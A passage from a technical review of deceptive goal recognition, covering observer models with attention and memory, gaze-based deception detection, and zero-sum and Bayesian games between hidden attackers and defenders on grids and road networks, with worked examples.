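Here β is the observer's confidence, which depends only on the latest move. It is 1 if that move was an efficient step towards the goal the observer already favoured. Otherwise, it falls exponentially with the move's inefficiency. In one example, an actor zigzags between two decoys and then goes to its real goal. An ordinary recognizer gives the real goal a probability of 0.49 on arrival, ahead of both decoys, while the extended model gives one of the decoys 0.96.

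The effect is just as strong on the two-goal grid. After the actor visited the left corner, this observer would still give that corner a probability above 0.999 when the actor was standing in the right corner. Under the ordinary formula, no path could move the last deceptive point any closer to the real goal, but that point no longer limits a deceiver facing this observer.

Masters and colleagues present the updating of priors as a more careful use of Bayes' rule, but this is doubtful. The cost difference at each step already covers the whole remembered path, so multiplying it into the previous beliefs counts the early moves repeatedly. That would be an error in a recognizer meant to find the true goal. It may be a reasonable description of people, though, since they cite an earlier experiment in which human observers settled on a goal too soon and clung to it.

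The model also limits attention and memory. When several events happen at once, the observer registers only the one with the highest product of salience and relevance. Relevance is the rationality measure the remembered path would have if the new event were added. An efficient path to a decoy therefore draws attention away from a less direct path to the real goal. Remembered events fade at a fixed rate and eventually disappear. An observer who forgets where the actor started will measure its detours from the wrong place.

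*Extended Goal Recognition* (Masters, Smith and Kirley, 2021), a companion article about stage magic, points out that magicians reliably deceive audiences who know they are about to be deceived. Those audiences are suspicious, but they still don't know where to look. A guard watching surveillance screens has the same weaknesses of attention and memory, although a machine that records everything does not.

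It is uncertain how well any of this predicts human judgement. Masters and colleagues support their model with worked examples and established psychology. *Towards Computational Modeling of Human Goal Recognition* (2022) re-examined an experiment in which 30 people watched a robot arm move towards one of two goals along 14 paths. People recognized the goal fastest on paths that stayed furthest from the other one, even very inefficient paths. None of the cost-based recognizers in the comparison accounted for their decisions. The paper suggests that people had learned the odd paths during the experiment. A recognizer that combined a library of known paths with the usual cost calculation fitted the data better.

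### Movements that are hard to fake

If an observer can't tell a deceiver from an honest actor by their route, another kind of evidence may work better. A rugby player doing a side-step pretends to run one way and then cuts the other. Brault, Bideau and colleagues (2012), in *Detecting Deception in Movement*, describe how the attacker exaggerates movements of the head, upper body and outer foot, none of which determines the final direction. The attacker's centre of mass can't move far in the false direction, or the attacker couldn't turn back.

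Brault and colleagues showed virtual attackers to 14 professional players and 14 people who had never played. The professionals relied on the attacker's centre of mass and judged the final direction better than the novices, who relied on the upper body and foot. When participants could move to intercept the attacker, the professionals waited longer before committing and made fewer errors.

Experience does not always help people see through deception. *Influence of sport expertise in facilitating and inhibiting the recognition of the opponent's intentions in sailing* describes a boxing experiment in which experts responded to 47 per cent of feints and beginners to 23 per cent. An expert who has learned to react to the early signs of a punch may be easier to fool with a feint that imitates them.

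### Reading the eyes

People usually look at places that matter to their plans, and they find this hard to suppress. Le and colleagues build on an earlier study of the board game Ticket to Ride, which found that players gave away information through their gaze even when they knew their opponent could see where they were looking.

Le and colleagues combine gaze with movement. The older recognizer they extend counts how often and how long a person looks at each goal, and treats more looking as a sign of more interest. This goes wrong when somebody stares at a decoy, so they add an *honesty degree* for each goal:

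h = 1 / (1 + exp(0.05 · (t − 350)))

Here t is the time in milliseconds the person has looked at the goal. At 300 milliseconds, about the length of an average fixation, h is 0.92, and at 400 it is 0.08. The definition has a problem because the threshold comes from the length of a single fixation, while t adds up all the fixations on a goal, so two ordinary looks are enough to bring h close to zero.

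A second measure, *visual acuity*, allows for the fact that a person can see a goal without looking straight at it. It takes some of the time spent on a suspicious goal and credits it to other goals. The credit is smallest near the point of gaze and grows with distance up to the edge of peripheral vision, on the assumption that a deceiver looks well away from the real goal. The final formula multiplies everything together:

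P(G | moves, gaze) = α · exp(−cost difference) · h(G) · adjusted gaze score(G)

Suppose a person looks at a decoy for 400 milliseconds and at the real goal for 200, and the acuity function is 0.5. If only looking time counts, the older gaze formula gives the real goal a probability of 0.47. The new formula gives it 0.93 before movement is added.

Le and colleagues tested this in two games. In the first, 30 people steered a vehicle across 10 maps in each of three rounds. They played honestly in the first round, took deceptive routes in the second, and tried to deceive with both their routes and their eyes in the third. In the second game, Ticket to Ride, 40 people competed in pairs to claim railway routes between cities. The player whose gaze was tracked either did not know that the opponent could see it, or knew and tried to mislead the opponent. The recognizer predicted which routes that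 player would claim. The table shows the average probability each method gave to the correct answer.

| Method | Navigation: honest | Navigation: deceptive route | Navigation: deceptive route and gaze | Ticket to Ride: natural gaze | Ticket to Ride: deceptive gaze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movement only | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Movement and unadjusted gaze | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.45 |
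| Adjusted gaze only | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| Movement and adjusted gaze | 0.64 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.59 |

In the navigation game, deception lowered the accuracy of every method. Adjusting for deceptive gaze raised the probability from 0.30 to 0.41, which made up for the loss caused by false looks but was no better than ignoring gaze altogether. Gaze did help the recognizer settle on the right goal earlier.

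In Ticket to Ride, the adjusted method did much better than using movement alone, and it was more accurate when players were trying to deceive. Its area under the precision-recall curve, another measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect, rose from 0.74 with natural gaze to 0.95 with deceptive gaze. For the method that assumed gaze was honest, the area fell from 0.46 to 0.31. Players who were trying to mislead seem to have stared for long periods, which the honesty degree could detect.

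Le and colleagues attribute the difference between the games to how much the players needed to look. A player can remember one marked square on a small map, but has to keep checking the routes on a map of North America. Gaze is informative when the task requires the actor to look, much as a rugby player's need to turn back limits how their centre of mass can move.

An observer may also be able to detect deception from eye movements without being able to tell what kind it is. Foucher, de Leon-Martinez and Moro (2025), in *Eye Movements as Indicators of Deception*, asked people to use their eyes to reveal the number on a card, to conceal it, or to suggest a false number. A trained classifier distinguished revealing from concealing with up to 74 per cent accuracy. When it also had to identify faking, its best accuracy was 49 per cent, compared with about 33 per cent for guessing.

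The honesty degree does not rest on a physical constraint, so an actor who knows the formula can use it to deceive the recognizer. If the person in the earlier example looks at the real goal for 400 milliseconds and at the decoy for 200, the adjusted gaze score gives the real goal a probability of only 0.07. Le and colleagues told the navigation players in the final round that their gaze would be used to infer their intentions, but a player who also knew about the 350-millisecond threshold could have deceived the recognizer by staring at the real goal.

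## Zero-sum games between a hidden attacker and a defender

Other fixed rules for interpreting behaviour have the same weakness as the 350-millisecond threshold, and changing the rule helps only until the actor adapts. Some researchers therefore model the observer and the actor as players in a zero-sum game and solve for both strategies at once.

Most of these models come from security, so the actor is an attacker and the observer is a defender with guards, sensors or other resources to allocate. When both sides play their equilibrium strategies, the defender's average payoff is the *value* of the game. The defender's equilibrium strategy secures at least this value against any attacker the model allows, including one that makes mistakes or isn't trying to deceive anyone. The defender therefore doesn't have to guess how deceptive the attacker is, but it must know the payoffs and the routes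 or plans available.

### Hiding a plan from noisy sensors

Braynov proposed a game of this kind in 2006. As *Game-theoretic Approach to Adversarial Plan Recognition* (Lisý, Píbil and colleagues, 2012) describes it, the attacker moves through a graph of possible attack steps towards one of a few targets, while the defender removes one edge per move. The framework relied on a separate plan recognizer, and Braynov did not test it.

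In the game that Lisý and colleagues designed themselves, an attacker carries out a plan one action at a time, and the defender chooses a sensor setting at each step. Neither sees the other's choices. The defender receives only a report of the attacker's latest action, which may be wrong. The attacker's payoff is

value of the plan / (1 + number of actions reported correctly)

so a plan worth 80 brings in only 20 if the sensors identify three of its actions.

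Lisý and colleagues apply the assumption of rationality more strictly than earlier work did. In their example, an attacker chooses among plans A, B and C, with expected payoffs of 9, 9 and 7. The observations alone give the plans probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. An ordinary recognizer picks C, and so does an older method that multiplies each probability by the payoff. Lisý and colleagues rule out C, because a rational attacker would not accept 7 when it could have 9, and pick B. This makes good use of the attacker's incentives, but if either side has misjudged the payoffs, the defender may have ruled out the true plan before observing anything.

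The full game is usually too large to solve exactly. With five choices per player and ten moves, its tree has more than 10^20 nodes. Lisý and colleagues instead build a smaller tree for each player by sampling. Their program plays the game against itself millions of times, and each player gradually favours the actions that have worked well. The researchers expected this process to converge to an equilibrium but did not have a full proof.

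Lisý and colleagues tested the method on a simulated computer network. The attacker had 12 actions, such as scanning the network or sending malware by email, which combined into more than 150,000 plans. The defender's intrusion detection system had three settings, each better at detecting some actions than others. They compared their game-theoretic defender with defenders that kept one setting throughout, defenders that chose settings at random, and one that knew the attacker's plan and always used the best setting for the next action. Over five attack plans, the game-theoretic defender held the attacker to a significantly lower payoff than the fixed and random defenders did, and it came close to the defender that knew the plan. It ranked the true plan first in 38.6 per cent of runs, and the plan's median rank was fifth.

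That is impressive with 150,000 plans to choose from, but the same program had selected the five test plans as likely choices for a rational attacker. The defender did very well on the two plans the program rated most probable and worst on the one it rated least probable. The comparison also included no other plan recognizer, so it shows that adapting the sensors helps, but not how much the game theory adds to recognition itself.

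*A Generative Game-Theoretic Framework for Adversarial Plan Recognition* (Le Guillarme, Mouaddib and colleagues, 2015) removed the need for a ready-made list of plans. Its program projects the situations that could arise and solves a separate game for each goal the attacker might have. Each solution contains an optimal plan for the attacker and a best response for the defender. The defender then infers which of these plans the attacker is following. Because each game has only one goal, the attacker has no reason to disguise it, and the paper left deception for later work.

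### Guarding a target at every step

*Game-theoretic Goal Recognition Models with Applications to Security Domains* (Ang, Chan and colleagues, 2017) makes uncertainty about the goal part of the game. An attacker crosses a graph from a known starting point to a target that only the attacker knows, though the defender knows how likely each target is. At every step, the attacker moves to a neighbouring point while the defender chooses one target to protect. The attacker can't see the defender's choices.

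The attacker loses d with each step, plus a further q if the defender is protecting the real target during that step. When the attacker arrives, it gains u, which may differ between targets. The defender's payoffs are the negatives of these. A rational attacker always reaches its target, so the main question is how much the defender protects that target before then. A short route gives the defender fewer chances to guess correctly, but it may reveal the target early.

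A complete strategy for the defender specifies what to do after every possible history, and the number of histories grows exponentially. Ang and colleagues therefore consider *stationary* strategies, in which the defender's choice depends only on where the attacker is. When the attacker is at position s, the defender protects target θ with probability f(θ, s).

The best stationary strategy is the solution of a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that standard software solves efficiently. Write P(θ) for the prior probability of target θ, and V(θ, s) for the total payoff the defender can still count on when an attacker with that target is at s. The defender chooses the probabilities f to maximise

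the sum over all targets of P(θ) · V(θ, start)

subject to a constraint for every target θ, every position s other than θ, and every neighbouring position j:

V(θ, s) ≤ d + q · f(θ, s) + V(θ, j)

If j is the target, V(θ, j) is zero and the right-hand side is reduced by u. The probabilities at each position must also add up to 1. The constraint must hold for every neighbour because the attacker chooses the move and will pick the one that leaves the defender worst off.

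Every linear program has a *dual*, a second program with one variable for each constraint of the first and the same optimal value. In this case, each of the main constraints corresponds to a possible move by the attacker. The dual variable λ(θ, s, j) is the probability that the attacker has target θ and moves from s to j. These probabilities behave like water in pipes, since the amount flowing into a position equals the amount flowing out. Dividing the flow along one edge by the total flow out of the position gives the attacker's strategy there:

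probability of moving from s to j = λ(θ, s, j) / sum over all neighbours k of λ(θ, s, k)

Solving the linear program therefore gives both the defender's protection probabilities and the attacker's routes.

The two-goal grid is small enough to solve by hand. With q = 1 and d = u = 0, the defender's payoff is the number of steps it protects the real goal. One optimal defence is to pick a corner at random until the attacker is one move from a corner, and then to protect that corner. If the attacker enters a corner and the game continues, the defender protects the other corner. The table shows the defender's average payoff against an attacker that wants the right-hand corner.

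| Attacker's route | Moves | Defender's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Up the middle column, then right | 5 | 3 |
| Up and right alternately | 5 | 3 |
| Up the middle, one step left, then right | 7 | 3.5 |
| To the left corner first, then right | 9 | 4.5 |

Stepping next to the decoy draws the guard there for one step, but the walk back gives the defender another chance to guess correctly. The second route, which is honest, does as well as the first only because this defence does not respond to early turns. If the defender slightly favoured the nearer corner whenever the attacker left the middle column, this would make turning early worse for the attacker and still guarantee a payoff of 3.

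No defence can guarantee more than 3 points on average. If the attacker walks up the middle column whichever corner it is targeting, the defender can only guess on its first four choices, which earn half a point each on average, and the fifth earns at most one point. This limit holds even if the defender remembers every move, so a stationary defence is as good as any on this grid.

### Whether the defender needs a memory

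For graphs in general, Ang and colleagues proved the more limited result that the linear program does not overestimate what the stationary defence guarantees. Against a stationary defender, the attacker faces an ordinary shortest-path problem in which leaving position s adds d + q · f(θ, s) to the path length. The best move in such a problem depends only on the current position, so the attacker gains nothing by taking its earlier moves into account.

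They left open whether a defender who remembers the attacker's route can guarantee more. They expected stationary strategies to be at least a good approximation, since the attacker's position already reveals much about its intentions. This is plausible and resembles Masters and Sardina's finding that an actor's starting point and current position are enough to rank its goals. But that finding applies to observers who judge a route by its cost. In a game, if attackers with different targets tend to take different routes to the same place, the route can provide further evidence of the target.

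The last route in the table shows what a stationary defender can miss. After the attacker visits the left corner and sets off for the right one, the defender sends the guard back to the left for a step because the attacker is again one move from that corner. A defender who remembered the visit would have protected the right corner from then on, for a payoff of 6 instead of 4.5. This doesn't affect the value of the game on the grid, because a rational attacker would not take that route, but it might affect the value on a map where good routes cross and separate again.

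In *Stochastic Games with a Single Controller and Incomplete Information*, Vieille, Solan and Rosenberg (2004) studied related games in which only one player has private information. They proved that such a game has a value if the informed player also controls how the state changes, as Ang and colleagues' attacker does. A game has a value when the highest payoff one player can guarantee equals the lowest payoff to which the opponent can hold that player. If the uninformed player controls how the state changes, the game may have no value.

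*Security Strategies of Both Players in Asymmetric Information Zero-Sum Stochastic Games* (2017) credits Renault with showing that the informed player can secure its best guarantee using only the current state and its own past actions. An attacker could therefore ignore what the defender has done, but it might still need to consider its own route, which may already have revealed information. *Fast Strategy Solving for the Informed Player* (2026) cites Aumann and Maschler's finding that an informed player should sometimes reveal its information gradually, by choosing at random among signals. It also describes Hexner's homing game, in which an evader tries to finish close to a private target while a pursuer infers the target and tries to keep the evader away. Hexner found an exact formula for how the evader should signal, but only for a special class of games with linear dynamics and quadratic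 costs.

Ang and colleagues experimented mainly with a second model, in which the defender also blocks roads before the attacker sets off. They did not test whether their defender recognises goals better than an ordinary recogniser.

### Choosing when to commit

In Ang and colleagues' game, the defender can protect a different target at every step. But commanders who send their only available troops to one location often can't call them back in time, so they also have to decide how long to watch before committing.

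In Le Guillarme and colleagues' simulations of urban warfare, whether a defender did better by waiting for certainty or by always acting on the most probable goal depended on which of six possible goals the attacker had. For one goal, a defender that waited recognised the goal in time in 18 per cent of runs, while one that acted on the most probable goal did so in 80 per cent. For another goal, waiting succeeded in every run and acting early succeeded in 89 per cent.

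In *Speed vs Accuracy in Goal Recognition for Time-Sensitive Applications*, Bernardini, Fagnani and Franco (2025) made this decision part of the game. The attacker has a fixed target and chooses a route to it from a list that both sides know. The defender watches and at some point commits to protecting one target. Its payoff is zero if it picks the wrong target, and otherwise the probability that protection arrives in time, which is higher the further the attacker still has to go.

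The defender needs a plan that covers every route the attacker might take. Bernardini and colleagues describe this plan with a *prefix cut*. A prefix is the first part of a route, and a prefix cut is a set of prefixes such that every route begins with exactly one of them. The defender watches until the attacker completes one of these prefixes, then commits to the target the plan assigns to it. A prefix can be empty, in which case the defender commits before the attacker sets off.

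In their worked example, the attacker is equally likely to want either of two targets. Each target has a direct route of length 3 and an ambiguous route of length 4. Each direct route passes a landmark after 1 unit. The two ambiguous routes are identical for the first 2 units and then separate, and each passes another landmark 1 unit from its target. If the defender commits to the correct target when the attacker is a distance x from it, the defence succeeds with probability x/4.

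The defender has three sensible times to commit. At the start, it can only guess. At the first landmark, it knows the target if the attacker took a direct route, but must guess if the route is ambiguous. It can also keep watching an attacker on an ambiguous route until the routes separate. The table gives the defender's chance of success in each case.

| When the defender commits | Attacker takes direct route | Attacker takes ambiguous route |
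|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1/2 · 3/4 = 3/8 | 1/2 · 1 = 1/2 |
| At the first landmark | 2/4 = 1/2 | 1/2 · 2/4 = 1/4 |
| Once the target is certain | 2/4 = 1/2 | 1/4 |

The last two rows are equal because waiting for certainty until the ambiguous routes separate doubles the defender's chance of choosing the right target but halves the distance left.

If the attacker always went direct, the defender would wait for the first landmark and succeed half the time. If the attacker always took the ambiguous route, the defender would guess at the start and also succeed half the time. The attacker does better by mixing the two so that the defender gains nothing from either kind of timing. Let p be the probability of going direct. Then

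(3/8)p + (1/2)(1 − p) = (1/2)p + (1/4)(1 − p), and therefore p = 2/3

The defender makes the attacker indifferent in the same way. If w is the probability of committing at the start,

(3/8)w + (1/2)(1 − w) = (1/2)w + (1/4)(1 − w), and therefore w = 2/3

In the equilibrium that Bernardini and colleagues report, the attacker takes a direct path two thirds of the time. The defender commits at the start two thirds of the time, choosing a target at random. The rest of the time, the defender can use either of the later decision times or a mixture of them. The value of the game is 5/12, or about 0.42.

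Watching the attacker helps the defender surprisingly little here. A defender who couldn't watch would guess at the start, the attacker would go direct, and the defence would succeed with probability 3/8. If the defender knew the target from the beginning, that probability would be 3/4. Observation raises it from 3/8 to 5/12, which closes only a ninth of the gap. The strategy that guarantees 5/12 also does no better against an honest attacker that always goes direct, although waiting for the first landmark would succeed against that attacker half the time.

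The result also depends on how quickly protection becomes less effective. In a second version of the example, the defence always succeeds if the defender commits to the right target at a distance of 3 or more. In this version, the longer route gives the defender no advantage at the start, and the attacker takes it at least half the time. The defender always commits at the start and gains nothing by watching the attacker, and the value of the game is 1/2.

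### Computing the decision points

A realistic map has far too many prefix cuts to list, so Bernardini and colleagues show how to find a best response for each side without listing them.

The attacker can plan for each target separately. For each point along a route to the target, it multiplies the probability that the defender will commit to that target at that point by the probability that protection will then arrive in time. It adds these products for each route and chooses the route with the lowest total.

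For the defender, finding a best response is an *optimal stopping* problem, in which a player receives information step by step and must choose when to act. After each prefix, the defender calculates the gain from committing to each target by multiplying the target's probability, given how the attacker chooses routes, by the average chance that protection would arrive in time. The best choice is not always the most probable target. Suppose the success probability is again x/4, and one target has a probability of 0.6 but is 1 unit from the attacker, while another has a probability of 0.4 and is 3 units away. Protecting the first succeeds with probability 0.15 and protecting the second with probability 0.3, so the defender should protect the less likely target.

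The defender then works backwards from the ends of the routes:

value of a prefix = the larger of (value of committing now) and (average value after one more move)

The defender commits at the first prefix where committing is worth at least as much as waiting. In the example, when the attacker goes direct two thirds of the time, committing and waiting are both worth 5/12 at the start, so the defender is willing to randomise between them.

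To find an equilibrium, Bernardini and colleagues use *fictitious play*, in which each player repeatedly chooses a best response to the average of the other's past play. Suppose that in the first round of the example, the attacker goes direct and the defender commits at the start. In the second round, the attacker goes direct again and the defender waits for a landmark. In the third, the attacker switches to the ambiguous route because the defender has now used each approach once. The attacker has then gone direct twice and taken the ambiguous route once, which matches the equilibrium proportions, though later rounds move the proportions away again before they settle. Robinson proved in 1951 that the averages always converge to an equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games.

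### Tests on larger maps

Bernardini and colleagues tested the method on a 30-by-30 grid and on a 256-by-256 map of part of Shanghai with obstacles. For each map and each number of targets from two to five, they ran 200 problems with the start and targets placed at random. The attacker could choose from up to 1,000 routes per target. Fictitious play ran for 10,000 rounds on the grid and 1,000 on the Shanghai map.

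Bernardini and colleagues compared their equilibrium defender with defenders following two simple rules. Under the first rule, the defender commits at the start to the furthest target. Under the second, it waits until the attacker has halved its original distance to some target, then protects that target. The equilibrium defender did considerably better than both on both maps, especially when there were many targets. Its success rate generally fell as the number of targets grew, although on the Shanghai map it rose slightly between four and five targets, which they attribute to the map's layout.

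Apart from approximation error, an equilibrium defence can't lose a comparison like this, because no other strategy does better against an equilibrium attacker or has a higher guarantee against an attacker that adapts. The useful finding is therefore the size of the advantage, which depends on how good the rival rules are. Neither rule infers anything from the shape of a route. Bernardini and colleagues say they could not compare their method directly with traditional goal recognition because the two frameworks are too different. But one could add a stopping rule to a cost-based recognizer, such as committing once a target's probability passes 0.9, and comparing against that would be a more demanding test.

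Another limitation is that Bernardini and colleagues generated the attacker's list of routes with Yen's algorithm, which finds the shortest routes first. On an open grid, a target seven rows and six columns away already has 1,716 shortest routes, so a list of a thousand would contain no detours. For distant targets on the grid, the simulated attacker could keep its goal ambiguous by choosing among equally short routes, but it could not exaggerate by walking towards a decoy and turning back. The equilibrium defence has no instructions for an attacker that does this, because its guarantee covers only the routes on the list.

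## How a deceiver and a defender behave in Bayesian equilibrium

Bernardini and colleagues' defence does not account for a walk to a decoy and back if that route is missing from the attacker's list of routes. In *Deceptive Path Planning: A Bayesian Game Approach*, Rostobaya, Berneburg and colleagues (2025) let the attacker take any route through a road network instead of choosing from a list, and give the defender a rule for responding to every possible move. They also work out what the defender should believe at each point along the route.

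### Beliefs that fit the deception

When the goal is hidden, the defender's beliefs should depend on how the attacker deceives, and the attacker's best deception depends on how the defender will act on those beliefs. A perfect Bayesian equilibrium, or a variant like the one in *Strategic Concealment of Environment Representations in Competitive Games* (2025), determines the beliefs and the deception together.

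Suppose the defender gives goal 1 a probability of b. The attacker then makes a move that it would make with probability m₁ if it wanted goal 1 and m₂ if it wanted goal 2. The new probability of goal 1 is

b · m₁ / (b · m₁ + (1 − b) · m₂)

Because m₁ and m₂ come from the attacker's strategy, the defender needs a theory of how each type plays, and the theory has to stay true once the attacker knows it. The theory that only an attacker that wants the left corner goes left does not meet this requirement, because if the defender believed it, attackers bound for the right corner would start by going left and make it false.

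### Two goals and a supply of defences

In the game that Rostobaya and colleagues analyse, an attacker moves through a graph with two candidate goals. Both players know the graph and the prior probability of each goal, but only the attacker knows which goal is real. Each time the attacker moves along an edge, the defender sees the move and assigns defences to one of the goals. The amount equals the length of the edge, since a longer journey gives the defender more time. The defender can't move defences once they are assigned.

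The payoff is the total defence at the real goal when the attacker arrives. The attacker wants this to be low and the defender wants it to be high, so the game is zero-sum. If the defender knew the real goal, it would put all its defence there, the attacker would take the shortest route, and the payoff would be the length of that route. An attacker that enters the wrong goal and leaves reveals its real goal, and the full distance between the two goals is then added to the payoff.

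Suppose an attacker is heading for either a harbour, with probability 0.6, or an airfield, with probability 0.4. A road of length 2 leads from the start to a first junction. From there, a direct road of length 5 goes to the harbour, and a link road of length 4 goes to a second junction. The second junction is 3 from the harbour and 2 from the airfield. The shortest route to the harbour therefore takes the direct road and has length 7, and the shortest route to the airfield takes the link road and has length 8.

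### Defending in proportion to new progress

Rostobaya and colleagues start with a defence that makes deception useless for the likelier type, here the attacker that wants the harbour. The defender keeps track of c, the shortest distance to the harbour from any point the attacker has visited so far. When the attacker takes a road of length w and c falls from c(old) to c(new), the defender protects the harbour with probability

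(c(old) − c(new)) / w

and otherwise protects the airfield. The result is never above 1, because a road of length w can't bring the attacker more than w closer.

| Road | Length | New progress towards harbour | Probability of protecting harbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start to first junction | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| First junction to harbour | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| First junction to second junction | 4 | 2 | 1/2 |
| Second junction to harbour | 3 | 3 | 1 |
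| Second junction to airfield | 2 | 0 | 0 |

On each road, an attacker that wants the harbour should expect the defences there to grow by w times this probability, which is exactly c(old) − c(new). Over a whole journey, the intermediate distances cancel:

total = c at the start − c at the end = 7 − 0 = 7

This attacker's cost is 7 on the direct road. Its cost is also 7 if it goes round by the second junction, since 2 + 2 + 3 = 7, although that route has a length of 9. The defender spends the extra time on the airfield. Any other route that avoids the airfield also has a cost of 7. Going to the airfield first can't reduce the cost, because the attacker's cost would then include the whole distance from there to the harbour, which is at least as much as the progress it had left to make.

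Only new progress counts, so if the attacker steps back and then returns, the defender protects the airfield during both moves. An attacker that wants the airfield therefore gains nothing by moving back and forth, and the paper proves that it never gains by visiting the same point twice.

### The route of the less likely type

The attacker that wants the airfield looks for the route along which this defence puts the least on the airfield. On the map, that route goes to the first junction, along the link road and on to the airfield. The defence puts 0, 2 and 2 on the airfield along the three roads, a total of 4 for a journey of 8. If the attacker visited the harbour first, the defence would put nothing on the airfield during that leg, but 5 on it as the attacker went from the harbour to the airfield.

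Rostobaya and colleagues divide this route into three phases by what the defender does. In phase one, the defender always protects the likelier goal. Phase two runs from the first time it might protect the less likely goal to the last time it might protect the likelier one. In phase three, it protects only the less likely goal. On the map, each phase lasts for one road. On other maps, one or two phases may be missing. If only phase three exists, the two types take different routes from the start, so neither can hide its goal.

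The defender's rule is worth following only if the defender's beliefs support it. The defender's allocations don't affect where the attacker goes or what the defender will learn later, so it has no reason to think ahead and should protect the more probable goal at every step. Choosing at random, as the rule requires on the link road, is optimal only if both goals have a probability of 0.5.

The attacker that wants the harbour makes this happen by sometimes taking the link road too. Let p be the probability that it does so. The attacker that wants the airfield always takes the link road, so the two goals are equally probable there if

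0.6 · p = 0.4, and therefore p = 2/3

In general, the likelier type follows the other type's route through phase two with probability b₂/b₁ and then turns off towards its own goal. Otherwise, it turns off at the end of phase one. Here b₁ is the prior of the likelier goal and b₂ is the prior of the less likely one. (One sentence in the paper assigns these probabilities to the wrong paths, but the formula and the worked example agree with the version given here.) For the map, this gives the following beliefs.

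| What the defender sees | Probability of harbour | What it protects |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker heads for first junction | 0.6 | Harbour |
| Attacker takes direct road to harbour | 1 | Harbour |
| Attacker takes link road | 0.5 | Either, with equal probability |
| Attacker goes from second junction to harbour | 1 | Harbour |
| Attacker goes from second junction to airfield | 0 | Airfield |

The defender's probability that the attacker wants the harbour never rises while the attacker stays on the airfield route, because an attacker that wants the airfield always stays on that route and one that wants the harbour may leave it.

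The defender's rule is now optimal given its beliefs, and each attacker's route is a best response to that rule. The average payoff is 0.6 · 7 + 0.4 · 4 = 5.8, compared with 7.4 if the defender knew the goal.

### Why neither side can stop randomising

If the attacker that wants the harbour changed how often it takes the link road, and the defender found out, the defender would no longer be indifferent there and would do better than 5.8.

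| Probability of taking link road when bound for harbour | Defender's best response on link road | Defender's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Protect airfield | 6.6 |
| 2/3 | Either | 5.8 |
| 1 | Protect harbour | 6.2 |

The defender has to randomise for a similar reason. If it protects the harbour with probability x when the attacker is on the link road, an attacker bound for the harbour faces an expected total of 2 + 4x + 3 by that route and 7 by the direct road. The two are equal only when x is 1/2. If x were slightly higher, this attacker would always take the direct road, so anyone on the link road would be heading for the airfield and the defender should protect the airfield. If x were slightly lower, this attacker would always take the link road, the harbour's probability would stay at 0.6, and the defender should protect the harbour.

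The attacker that wants the harbour gains nothing by taking the link road. It loses 7 either way, and the benefit goes to attackers that want the airfield. Taking the link road still makes sense for a headquarters that writes its orders before it knows the target, but a lone attacker that already knows its target has no reason to take it two thirds of the time rather than never. The defender's rule keeps the average at 5.8 or more whatever the attacker does, though the defender would miss the chance to raise it to 6.6 against an attacker that always goes straight to the harbour.

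A deceiver can make its opponent indifferent between two options without making the underlying possibilities equally likely. In *Asymmetric-Information Resource Allocation Games* (2026), the defender has private information and the attacker tries to infer it from where the defences go. In one example, the defender randomises so that the attacker, at its last decision, assigns the two possibilities probabilities of 0.53 and 0.47. Because the stakes differ between the attacker's two options, they are equally good at those odds rather than at even odds. The paper calls this purposeful deception, because it arises only where it improves the defender's result. Planners that reward deception for its own sake may mislead when there is nothing to gain.

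### What the equilibrium depends on

Rostobaya and colleagues prove that their method finds an equilibrium on any graph where both goals can be reached from every point. The method works for any prior. If the prior changes but the same goal remains more likely, the routes stay the same and only the probability of following the other type's route changes. If the harbour had a prior of 0.9, an attacker that wanted it would take the link road one time in nine.

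How much the attacker gains from secrecy depends heavily on the map. In the paper's 10-by-10 grid with obstacles, again with priors of 0.6 and 0.4, the likelier type's loss is 15, equal to its shortest distance. The overall average is 11.4, so the less likely type's loss is only 6. In the paper's tests on larger random grids, with 200 maps for each obstacle density, the share of the defence that the attacker avoided by hiding its goal fell on average as the obstacles became denser, but it also varied more. Obstacles helped the attacker when they kept the two types on the same route for longer, and helped the defender when they forced the types apart early.

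The defender's rule uses the prior only to decide which goal is likelier, so small errors in the prior often do no harm, but an error that reverses the order does. If the airfield actually had the 0.6 probability, a defender that still treated the harbour as likelier could guarantee an average of only 5.2. The same rule with the goals swapped would guarantee 6.0.

Other assumptions are harder to relax. With two goals, a defender that doesn't protect the harbour must protect the airfield, but with three it would need to know how to divide the remainder between the other two. Extending the method to more goals is work in progress. The method also assumes that both players see everything the attacker does, so the attacker can calculate the defender's belief exactly. If the defender had private or unreliable sensors, the attacker would have to form beliefs about the defender's beliefs, which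 the method avoids.

The defender also can't block the attacker's movement. If guards could close a road, their placement would affect what the defender learned next, and protecting the more probable goal at each step might no longer be best. A defender with only one guard to commit may also do better to wait, but in this game new defences arrive at every step, so the defender gains nothing by holding them back.

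The equilibrium is "weak", meaning that it does not determine what the defender believes after a move that neither type should make, such as turning back halfway. This matters less here than in games where the defender must base its response on a belief, because the progress rule still gives the defender an action after such a move.

### Guarding against the worst case

*The Eater and the Mover Game* (Rostobaya, Guan and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier game that needs no prior. A Mover crosses an open grid to collect bananas from one of two places. An Eater doesn't know which place the Mover is heading for, and after every move it eats one banana from either place or half a banana from each. The Mover wants to lose as few bananas as possible at its real goal. The Eater wants to maximise the smaller of the two amounts it would eat at the real goal, depending on which place that is.

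Every move on such a grid is either ambiguous, changing the distance to both goals equally, or explicit, bringing the Mover closer to one goal and further from the other. After an explicit move, the Eater eats from the goal the Mover has approached. After an ambiguous move, it adds the number of bananas already eaten at each goal to the Mover's remaining distance to that goal, then eats from the goal with the lower total, or half from each if the totals are equal. This keeps the two possible outcomes as close together as possible.

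The Mover's best response is to take a shortest path and make all the ambiguous moves first. Moving towards the decoy never helps. It draws one bite to the wrong place, but the Mover must later undo it with an extra move towards its real goal, and loses a banana there during that move. The false move can save at most one banana during later ambiguous moves, so at best the Mover breaks even. In the paper's example, the Mover loses four bananas if it makes its ambiguous moves first, five if it makes them last, and six if it moves towards the decoy.

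The grid from earlier sections, with goals in the top left and top right corners, shows what the defender gives up with each defence. Here the left corner is the more likely goal. The table gives the payoff when the attacker plays its best response, which in both cases is to go straight up the middle column and then turn.

| Defence | Attacker wants left | Attacker wants right | Average if left has probability 0.6 | Average if left has probability 0.9 |
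|---|---|---|---|---|
| New progress towards likelier goal | 5 | 2 | 3.8 | 4.7 |
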